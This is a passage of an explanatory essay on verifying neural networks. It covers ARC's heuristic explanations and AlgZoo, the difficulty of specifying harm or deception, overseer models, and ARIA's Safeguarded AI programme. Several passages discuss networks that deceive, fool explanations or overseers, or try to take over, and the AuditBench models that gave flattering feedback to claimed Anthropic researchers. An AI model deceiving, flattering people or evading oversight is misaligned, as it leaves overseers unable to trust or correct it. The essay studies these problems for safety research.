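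ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the best guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in all. A calculation shows that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. With all 20 calculations, the estimate becomes exact. (The true sum is 78, about as far from 90 as chance would suggest.)

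The example also shows that when a conclusion can be revised, correct calculations can make it less accurate. Nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more. If somebody supplied only those nine calculations, the estimate would rise to 109.5, further from the truth than the original guess. By contrast, no selection of valid proofs could make a sound verifier accept a false statement. The quality of an estimate therefore depends on how well someone has searched for structure, including structure that would move the estimate in the opposite direction. ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly, but nobody has yet defined how thorough a search must be.

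The presumption also separates ARC's estimates from estimates based on samples. A researcher at ARC illustrates this with the Liouville function, which is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd count. Suppose someone wants to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, computes it for 100 of them, and gets +1 for 60 and −1 for 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar. ARC's method gives an estimate of 0 for the other numbers, on the presumption that their values are unrelated to these 100, so its estimate of the overall average is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

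ARC calls an estimate of the second kind mechanistic, because it follows from the structure of the computation and does not depend on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The researcher admits that such an estimate could be terrible, since nobody has proved that the values are unrelated. ARC claims that if they are related, an argument exists that would reveal the relation and correct the estimate.

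ARC hasn't yet found exact rules for such an estimator. It would like one of the rules to be that the estimator can't predict its own errors. If the next argument can be predicted to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher. ARC tried to make this rule precise, met obstacles even with small and simple sets of arguments, and left the question open. The approach does work on at least one small network. For the Max-of-4 model, ARC approximated the error terms that the proofs had bounded, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy.

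### The Boolean circuit

If an explanation is neither a proof nor something a person can read, we need another way to judge whether it explains anything. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a phenomenon remains once one has the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so heads on a fair coin carries one bit and a 1-in-1,024 event carries ten. The total has two parts:

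$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first part counts the features of the explanation that happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon still is if the explanation is right.

ARC works through an example of this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven gates into a single value, and a final gate joins the two values. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

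| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so each of the 256 outputs adds one bit.

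The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so noting that it is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each TRUE then carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

The third row compares the two halves. Each connection into a gate in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, and either may carry a NOT. Exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT where the eight inputs enter. In every later pair, either both have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to specify, one for each of the 15 pairs.

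The pattern makes the halves always disagree at the inputs, a correlation of −1. If one assumes the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation weakens by half at each layer and is −0.125 at the final gate. That gate's inputs are then both FALSE slightly less than a quarter of the time, which raises the probability that it outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls by 15.08 bits, barely more than it took to specify the pattern.

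The last observation is that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND, and an AND wherever the top half has an OR. This takes seven bits, one for each of the seven pairs. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half. For example, if the top half were "A and B", the bottom half would be "not A or not B". One of the two halves is always true, so an OR of both always outputs TRUE, and nothing surprising remains.

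Running the circuit on all 256 input combinations also verifies it completely. This can be done without noticing any pattern, but it shows only that the circuit always outputs TRUE, while the 23-bit account explains why. As circuits get larger, the number of cases grows much faster than the length of the explanation. With 64 inputs, the same construction would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases to check, but an explanation of the same form would need only 191 bits. If someone later swapped a gate, a person who had only checked the cases would have to check them all again, while someone who had noticed the pattern would know which part of the argument had failed.

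In this circuit the best explanation is also a proof, but the two before it are not, since they only make an output of TRUE more likely. Surprise accounting gives credit for such partial explanations. It also uses a single unit to measure proof length and tightness, which the Max-of-4 work measured separately.

It also suggests when to stop looking. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied it with every choice negated, and joined the halves with an OR. This design fixed exactly 23 yes-or-no choices, which matches the 23 bits of the explanation, so there is no reason to expect a shorter one. Some phenomena have no short explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts and no explanation has a lower total than a table of those facts, ARC accepts the table as the explanation.

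### Finding explanations by training

People found the patterns in the circuit by looking at it, which won't work for a network with billions of weights. ARC suggests starting with a generic explanation that has many adjustable parameters and using gradient descent to minimise total surprise. This would probably have to happen during the network's training, so that the explanation could be adjusted as each new piece of structure forms.

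ARC has long regarded this search as the weakest part of its plan. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC's discussion of an earlier version of the plan, called finding good enough explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be tractable. In 2026, Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a behaviour, it can also explain it. He thinks the second is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

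### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how far the programme is from explaining a large model. It is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent most time on those that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which take in one number at a time and update a set of hidden units:

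$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right).$$

After the last number, another table of weights turns the hidden units into a score for each position. The task is to explain a network's accuracy on random numbers from a normal distribution. ARC considers a network fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights.

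The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two hidden units and 10 parameters. It takes two numbers and should pick the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two, but it picks the wrong one about once in 13,000 times. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the difference between the network's two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for fixed positive a₀ and a₁. In four regions, the larger coefficient is the one that gives the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore switches its answer slightly away from the line x₀ = x₁, and is wrong in the thin wedge between that line and where it switches. The wedge covers about one part in 2π × 2¹¹, or 12,900, of the plane, which is very close to the measured error rate.

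This explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them
- 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

ARC thinks that training plausibly needed about as much optimisation, and is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding. It also used the analysis to write down weights that make no errors. With those weights, after the network reads the second number, one hidden unit holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

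The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 percent accurate. Even for a network this small, checking every region separately would take too many steps for ARC to count the result as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number. They believe they understand this network "more-or-less" fully, and they built a version by hand that is 99.99 percent accurate.

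The third has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC doesn't understand it, though the researchers identified what five of the hidden units do. One approximately holds the largest number before the latest (or zero, if none is positive), and another holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the maximum of different subsets, one of which leaves out only the second-latest number. Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand from ten such maxima that is 99 percent accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units, and ARC hasn't managed to match most of the trained network's units to units in it. Most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many strong connections, and the approximations in the analysis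 produce errors that ARC hasn't dealt with.

ARC can't explain the 432-parameter network's accuracy, but it is easy to measure. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy mechanistically, as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It would consider success a major breakthrough, although easier than full understanding.

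Progress since January has been slight. Readers soon posted partial accounts. One reader fitted a formula that closely reproduced the activity of four hidden units but didn't examine ten of the others. Another found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the sequence. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, asked whether that account could be used to estimate the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. About six months after publication, he called the progress on these models "fairly marginal" and said that, leaving aside its research on other models, ARC was not much closer to meeting the challenge. Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

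One commenter on Christiano's post claims to have solved the 432-parameter network with a tool that computes its accuracy from the weights. The tool gives 0.953019, exactly the figure from random sampling. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and the code is private. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because a sampled accuracy has random error, and it would take well over 100 billion samples to make six decimal places reliable. The two figures may have come from the same samples, in which case the method isn't a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense.

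ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. But training puts structure into a network, and the AlgZoo results suggest that ARC can't yet handle that structure beyond a few dozen parameters.

### The choice of reference class

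The total surprise for the same circuit depends on what else might have happened. The final OR gate adds one bit only because ARC assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, noticing the OR would add four bits. Someone who considered only circuits made by copying and negating a random half would not be surprised at all that the output is always TRUE.

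ARC accepts this objection. It has called the choice of reference class (the set of alternatives and their probabilities) somewhat arbitrary and one obstacle to formalizing heuristic explanations. It wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, but its researchers haven't settled how to choose a reference class.

The difference between 107 and 23 bits is large enough to survive most reasonable choices of reference class, so surprise accounting can still rank the circuit's explanations. The definition of full understanding is more vulnerable, because it requires the surprise to match the amount of optimisation, and changing the reference class could change whether 40 bits counts as a match. ARC now mostly judges estimates by their error for a given amount of computation, which doesn't depend on a reference class. This only partly solves the problem, because it doesn't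 establish whether the network has been fully explained.

### Estimates without a guarantee

A more serious objection for verification is that a heuristic explanation can't guarantee anything. It assumes there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, but a dangerous failure may depend on structure that everyone missed. In the example with 100 leftover terms, the estimate of less than one in a billion would be unreliable if training had made the terms depend on one another.

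ARC's reply relies on its first bet, a version of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. The bet is that if a network's behavior differs greatly from a heuristic estimate of it, there must be a reason, and an explanation can include that reason. A search run alongside training should then find the link between the terms as it forms.

The reply shows at most that a correction exists. Until somebody finds it, the wrong estimate may look just like a right one, and people would have to rely on ARC's second bet, which Christiano thinks is more likely to fail than succeed. The researcher at ARC acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

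A mathematician who interned at ARC for about three months first rejected the whole idea and then changed position. The intern originally objected that ARC had conflated logic, which deals with what follows from what, with statistics, which deals with what is likely. The intern argued that one theory doesn't necessarily cover both just because simple guesses often work in both.

The no-coincidence principle later changed the former intern's mind. Suppose a circuit reads 20 bits, outputs five, and never outputs five zeros. A random function would have this property with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, so a circuit that has it almost certainly has it for a reason. The reason might be logical. For example, the circuit might output a zero only after finding a counterexample to a true statement. The reason might also be partly statistical. If one output bit depends on only three of the inputs,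 it has a 1 in 256 chance of always being 1, which is unlikely but not astronomically so. A complete list of reasons must include both kinds, so the attempt to combine logic and statistics makes sense after all.

The former intern reassessed whether the question is a good one, but not ARC's broadest hopes, and still expects any sufficiently general no-coincidence principle to fail. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can be used to build circuits whose surprising behaviour has a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. The former intern advised studying particular kinds of system and worrying less about universal claims. The AlgZoo challenge seems to fit that advice well.

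### Trust in an unreadable explanation

People can rely on a verifier's certificate without reading it, because a short program can check it. An unreadable heuristic explanation has no such checker, so people would have to trust both the algorithm that found it and the algorithm that uses it.

ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can check, but decided against it for two reasons. First, if researchers could show that their method gives accurate estimates on average over the randomness of training, they would not need to check each explanation. Second, some true explanations would take too much computation to check. Suppose a training procedure tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one that behaves unusually by chance. An algorithm with access to the training process can include this fact in its explanation, but no short argument from the final weights would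 establish it. Allowing for such cases without relying on an unchecked explanation would multiply the computation by roughly the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

The first reason is good if the guarantee exists, because people would trust a theorem about the method, much as they trust a proof that a certificate checker is sound. But ARC's general claim is still a conjecture, and it concerns averages. A method could be accurate on average over training runs and still be badly wrong about the rare run that produces a deceptive network, and developers might deploy that network.

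Another worry is that a network could learn during training to fool the explanation as well as the behavioural tests. Christiano answers that a mechanistic estimate depends on how the network produces its behaviour, so it could detect a network that behaves well on the training data while planning to act differently elsewhere, and training could penalise it. He adds that ARC would have to analyse its methods against a network that is deliberately trying to get a good score. Nobody can yet do that analysis for a real network, because nobody has a working method for trained networks of any size.

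ARC recommends a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, one of its former researchers, to people who want to understand the objections. One difficulty in that debate is that an explanation of a model has to take some facts about the world as given. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its data, and nothing in the computation explains why they do. But if an explanation could also take as given that the model always behaves well, it would explain nothing that matters.

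ARC's current answer is to let its method learn facts about the data from samples, but to require a mechanistic explanation for everything the network does with the data. The researcher at ARC justifies this by saying that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nature has not been optimised in that way. The distinction between data and network is sensible, though ARC has spent little time on the details, and it becomes harder to maintain when the data include the output of other AI systems.

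Even with a trustworthy estimator, people would still have to choose what to estimate. Christiano suggests estimating how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects this estimate to jump when a network starts trying to take over, unless the network could do so in a way that no investigation would notice. To cover that case, people might ask what a large investigation would find if every AI system were first shut down at the most incriminating moment. He thinks that answering such questions would give people most of what they need, but describes the approach as "still far from bulletproof".

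## Whether failures can be specified without knowing their causes

A verifier needs a property to prove, and ARC's estimator would need a quantity to estimate, so both require people to specify what counts as failure. For a sorting routine, this takes three lines. For a neural network, the difficulty depends on the property, because some properties take more knowledge of causes to write down than others. Often these causes lie outside the network, between its output and the resulting harm.

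### From output ranges to deception

An output range takes the least causal knowledge:

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad a \le f(x) \le b.$$

The requirement "The network never turns the rudder by more than 20 degrees" can be written without knowing what might push the output past the limit, though whoever chose 20 knew something about aircraft. Similarly, one ACAS Xu property says that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. People needed to know how aircraft collide to write this property, but they didn't need to know how a network might come to give bad advice.

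Robustness to small changes takes a guess. For an image x, the property is

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x).$$

Whoever writes this specification assumes that changes no larger than ε don't alter what the picture shows, and that these are the changes worth worrying about.

Harm can't be defined from the network's outputs alone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguish properties that relate inputs to outputs from properties that relate inputs to outcomes. "The recommended dose is at most 50 milligrams" is about an output. "The recommended dose doesn't injure the patient" is about an outcome, and it depends on facts such as how well the patient's kidneys work. To state it, one needs a model W of what happens in the world after each output:

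$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad P_W(\text{harm} \mid x, f(x)) \le \delta.$$

"The network never deceives anyone" may need causal knowledge about the network itself. A semi-formal version says that there is no input and no statement p for which all of the following hold:

- the output makes the listener more confident that p is true
- the network's internal state represents p as false
- the network gives this output because it will have that effect.

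Suppose two networks give identical outputs on every input, but one represents its false claims as false and the other is mistaken. Any property defined only by inputs and outputs holds for both networks or for neither, so it can't distinguish lying from error. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with harmful advice. One could require a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

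Some specifications could stand in for honesty without referring to a system's internal states. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. (It argues that safety in this strict sense is incompatible with its equally strict definitions of trust and general intelligence.) Defining honesty as never making a false claim would count innocent mistakes as dishonest and allow misleading truths. For example, a seller makes no false claim by saying that a car passed its last inspection without adding that the inspection was nine years ago.

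Another substitute is to compare several runs, for example by requiring the network to answer a question the same way no matter who asks it. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow hyperproperties as specifications. Requiring the same answer for everyone would catch the *AuditBench* models that gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. But someone would first have to suspect that the network's answers depend on who is asking, and a network that told everyone the same lie would still pass.

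A full specification of deception probably requires an account of what a belief looks like inside a network. That requires knowing how the network works, which is less than knowing how it would fail. Someone who could read a network's beliefs could specify deception without knowing which trigger would make the network lie.

### A true certificate about the wrong changes

The guess behind robustness to small changes can fail even for very simple pictures. Here are a 3 and an 8 drawn in white pixels (#) on black:

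```
.###.     .###.
#...#     #...#
....#     #...#
..##.     .###.
....#     #...#
#...#     #...#
.###.     .###.
```

If black is 0 and white is 1, turning the 3 into the 8 changes three pixels, a straight-line distance of √3, or about 1.73. Moving the 3 one pixel to the right, with black space around it, leaves it obviously a 3 but changes 18 pixels, a distance of √18, or about 4.24.

Suppose a verifier proves that a network's answer stays the same within a distance of 1 from the original 3. The network may still read the shifted 3 as a 7 without contradicting the proof. Extending the distance to 4.24 would cover the shifted 3, but the larger region also contains the 8, so the property would require the network to call an 8 a 3. No distance ε includes the harmless shift and excludes the change of digit. Measuring distance by the largest change to any single pixel doesn't separate them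 either, because both changes then have size 1. Randomized smoothing has the same limitation, because its guarantee also covers a fixed distance.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) names the two kinds of error. A sensitivity adversarial example changes the network's answer without changing the content, and an invariance adversarial example does the reverse. If every change up to ε preserves the content, invariance examples can exist only beyond ε. For the 3, ε must therefore stay below 1.73.

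Training a network to satisfy the wrong property can make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to changes that alter the content.

Someone who thinks of shifting the picture can specify the shifts directly. If the picture may move by up to two pixels in each direction, there are only 25 versions to check, and a program can run the network on all of them. Rotation and brightness also have few parameters. But fog and stickers on road signs also belong on the list, and nobody knows when it is complete. Each item comes from knowledge of how pictures can vary while showing the same thing, not of the network's internals. People also extend the list after seeing a network fail, which is how small changes got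 onto it.

### An overseer in place of a written specification

For the failures that worry alignment researchers most, nobody has even a rough stand-in like ε. Christiano wrote in 2018 that specification looks at first like "an unfixable deal-breaker" for verification. He worried less about network size, provided developers could train networks to be easy to verify and wanted to prove only an easy property that holds by a comfortable margin.

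He suggested replacing the written definition with a judge. Let O be an overseer who looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is catastrophic. The property is then

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad O(x, f(x)) \neq \text{catastrophic}.$$

The overseer has to recognise a failure when shown one, but doesn't have to predict how it would come about.

A mathematical claim can't contain a human being, so O has to be a model of the overseer. Christiano admitted that this leaves the problem of whether the model is right. He thought using a model still helped a little, because nobody needs to run it once the network is in use, so it can be much slower than the network and perhaps more reliable as a result. Verification would transfer the overseer model's reliability to the network. The image generators in VNN-COMP, each joined to a checking network, are small examples of a property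 that involves a second network.

Christiano also proposed building the overseer in steps by amplification, which turns a weak overseer into a stronger one, for example by having many copies of it work together. If people trust a model of the weak overseer, they can derive a trusted model of the stronger one. They would then train a fast network to match that model, verify the match, and start the next step from there. The first step still needs a trusted model to start from. He suggested restricting that step to a small range of questions, using weaker networks for it, or starting from a simple, explicit core of reasoning with no human in it. He thought none of his proposals was satisfactory on its own.

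Shah objected that most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, but consulting this one would take a great deal of compute. Christiano replied that making the specification faster than the network wouldn't really help. If running the network takes one unit of compute and consulting the overseer model takes three, a check takes four units, and even an overseer that took no compute would only reduce that to one.

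Shah then restated the objection, saying he expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the ratio to grow as the environment gets more complex. Christiano doubted that this is true in general. If nearly any network has the required property, while the useful behaviour takes almost all of a network's capacity, verification might not add much to the resources needed. Shah agreed that the number of queries was therefore not a clear obstacle.

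However, a property that is easy to satisfy may be hard to prove. A network with random weights will almost certainly never output a working plan for a coup, but no current verifier could prove this for a network the size of a language model. Shah had also pointed out that someone has to extend the specification to every possible input after consulting the real overseer about only a few of them. This difficulty would remain even if queries took fewer resources.

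The overseer may need causal knowledge too. Someone shown a thousand lines of code, or the formula of a new molecule, can't recognise it as catastrophic without working out what it would do. Christiano noted that this might require a solution to "informed oversight", the problem of giving the overseer enough of what the network knows to judge its outputs. If the overseer model wrongly approves some catastrophic outputs, a network that produces them can still pass verification, and training a network to satisfy the model would tend to push it towards such outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a general reason why a specification may have to be very accurate when a capable system is optimising against it.

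### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing down the causal knowledge so that people can inspect it. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

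"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for a world model, a specification and a verifier by how much safety each would give. World models range from none, through a black-box simulator learned from data, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. Specifications that hold in every possible world, and so need no world model, rank higher still. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for a person to read.

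No component has to describe how the AI system works inside, so the guarantee holds even if the system is uninterpretable. The verifier can check a single output, such as a plan or a program, instead of the system's billions of weights, which would avoid the problem of scale that stops current verifiers. But the world model has to describe how outputs lead to harm.

The chance that a world model is wrong weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system proved safe relative to the model is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. A guarantee of 99 percent over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

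People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model sometimes give a set of things a person might do instead of a prediction. The verifier then has to prove safety for everything in the set. Suppose the only assumption about people in a household robot's world model is that they move no faster than 2 metres per second, in any direction. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it can stay safe by keeping a metre away in addition to its own stopping distance, and working out that distance requires no knowledge of psychology.

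The same approach works badly for a chatbot. People might do almost anything after reading a message, so a verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would have to reject nearly every message. Interval arithmetic had this problem on the small network, where its bounds were correct but much too wide. To narrow the set of reactions, someone would have to know how people respond to what they read.

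*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, recommends it for AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. One critic, commenting on it, asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. In the same discussion, a commenter called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible".

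### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas like power grids under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an output through once someone has verified it. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

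To build a world model of pharmaceutical supply chains, one of the project teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. The team had to learn how a bad decision about stock or transport leads to a shortage of medicine, and none of this concerned neural networks.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple has since cancelled the phase that would have built specialised AI systems for the work, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved that phase's £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models, dropped the planned second round of physical applications, and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the programme had hypothesised that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that AI progress had shown this to be false. ARIA is now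 putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Nora Ammann (2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA therefore attributes the changes to the pace of AI and to politics, not to trouble with specifications. But the programme has moved to a field where specifications are easier to write. For example, "No message from outside can make this firewall leak a key" is a statement about software, which developers can write so that the statement can be proved. Ammann cites formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks in an earlier American programme, including on a manned helicopter.

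The revised thesis treats specification as an unsolved problem. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools help people discover that a specification leaves something out, but to judge an edge case, people still need to know whether it would be harmful.

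### Threat modelling and the DNA synthesiser

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to convince him that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which he describes as asking directly what people are worried about and why each thing would or wouldn't be a problem. He is therefore asking for the mechanisms by which failures would happen.

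Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in a human being does.

Andrew Dickson makes the argument at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation seems even harder to him, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and nobody knows in advance who will see it.

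Dickson also uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show what real proofs cover. Engineers verified that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

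One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a claim nobody needs. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a narrower property, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The two specifications need very different knowledge:

$$\text{safe: no sequence the machine makes harms anyone}$$
$$\text{listed: no sequence the machine makes is on the list } L$$

Specifying the first property requires knowing most of biology, while the second requires only the list, which virologists can write from what they already know. They can make the list more conservative by adding everything that closely resembles a listed pathogen, though some harmless orders would then be refused. But the second property doesn't cover a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list. Dickson is responding to a real position, since he quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as hoping to bound the risk of harmful applications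 for any sequence.

Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, objected that Dickson portrays the approach as promising a failure rate of zero, when a specification may itself contain probabilities. The definition does allow this, but Dickson had already answered part of the objection. He thinks an estimate that a machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. A very small bound on that probability would be interesting, but it would require a very accurate model of the biology.

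Omohundro replied, in the discussion of Dickson's post, that people should design systems to be verifiable. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Even if they do, that doesn't mean anyone can use the theory to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

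Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every situation that satisfies the axioms. If the axioms leave out a fact on which a system's safety depends, the system can be safe without any proof that it is. The theorem is therefore too weak to support another defence of the approach, in which it is taken to mean that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof.

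In that discussion, a critic imagined trying to prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. Specifying this would require knowing every way in which the rest of the world can break. Omohundro said that his aim is to protect infrastructure against attack, which suggests that people could instead prove that no program can harm a particular server. They can state this property without knowing any specific attack, because it covers all of them.

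This works for things that people can redesign. Engineers can replace a vulnerable server, but nobody can redesign the human immune system so that no DNA sequence harms it, or the human mind so that no message manipulates it. For those targets, the specification has to describe the harmful inputs, which requires knowing how they do harm.

Even to verify a server, someone has to specify what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, and few people would have thought to question that assumption before researchers discovered the mechanism.

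Young claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. The argument includes a proof that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Like the similar result about Reluplex, this concerns the worst case, and people can often choose an easier specification.

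### Failure modes and forbidden outcomes

Safety engineers have long used both approaches. Failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military introduced in the 1940s, starts from mechanisms. Analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would cause it, and what would happen next. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

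For the DNA synthesiser, the analysis might include the failure "the screening software accepts a dangerous order because its list is out of date". Invented scores of 10 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 7 for detection multiply to 210 out of a possible 1,000. An analyst who asked how the ordering process could fail might also think of a customer who orders a virus as several harmless fragments and joins them at home.

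Property checking starts from the forbidden outcome, which here is the machine making a sequence on the list. A proof that this cannot happen would rule out every bug in the screening code that could cause it, including bugs that no analyst would have imagined. But the proof takes the list as given, so it would hold even if the list were out of date. It would also hold if the customer collected fragments of a listed sequence, unless the list included those fragments.

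In fault tree analysis, engineers start with the forbidden outcome and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of redundant parts. Suppose two detectors each miss a danger once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million times. But whether they are independent depends on what causes them, which engineers can't learn from the forbidden outcome alone. If a tenth of the first detector's misses come from fog that also blinds the second, both miss the danger at least once in 10,000 times, which is at least a hundred times as often.

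A trained network has no list of parts with known failure modes, so an analyst can't check it part by part. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability might eventually supply such a list. Until then, engineers can treat the whole network as a single part that might output anything, and check what the rest of the system would let happen. If a network controls an infusion pump, a few lines of ordinary code can cap the dose, and engineers can verify those lines without knowing anything about the network. They still need a doctor to tell them the cap, and the method only works when the harm depends on a single quantity that code can limit, which isn't the case for a conversation.

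## Whether rare failures can be estimated without seeing one

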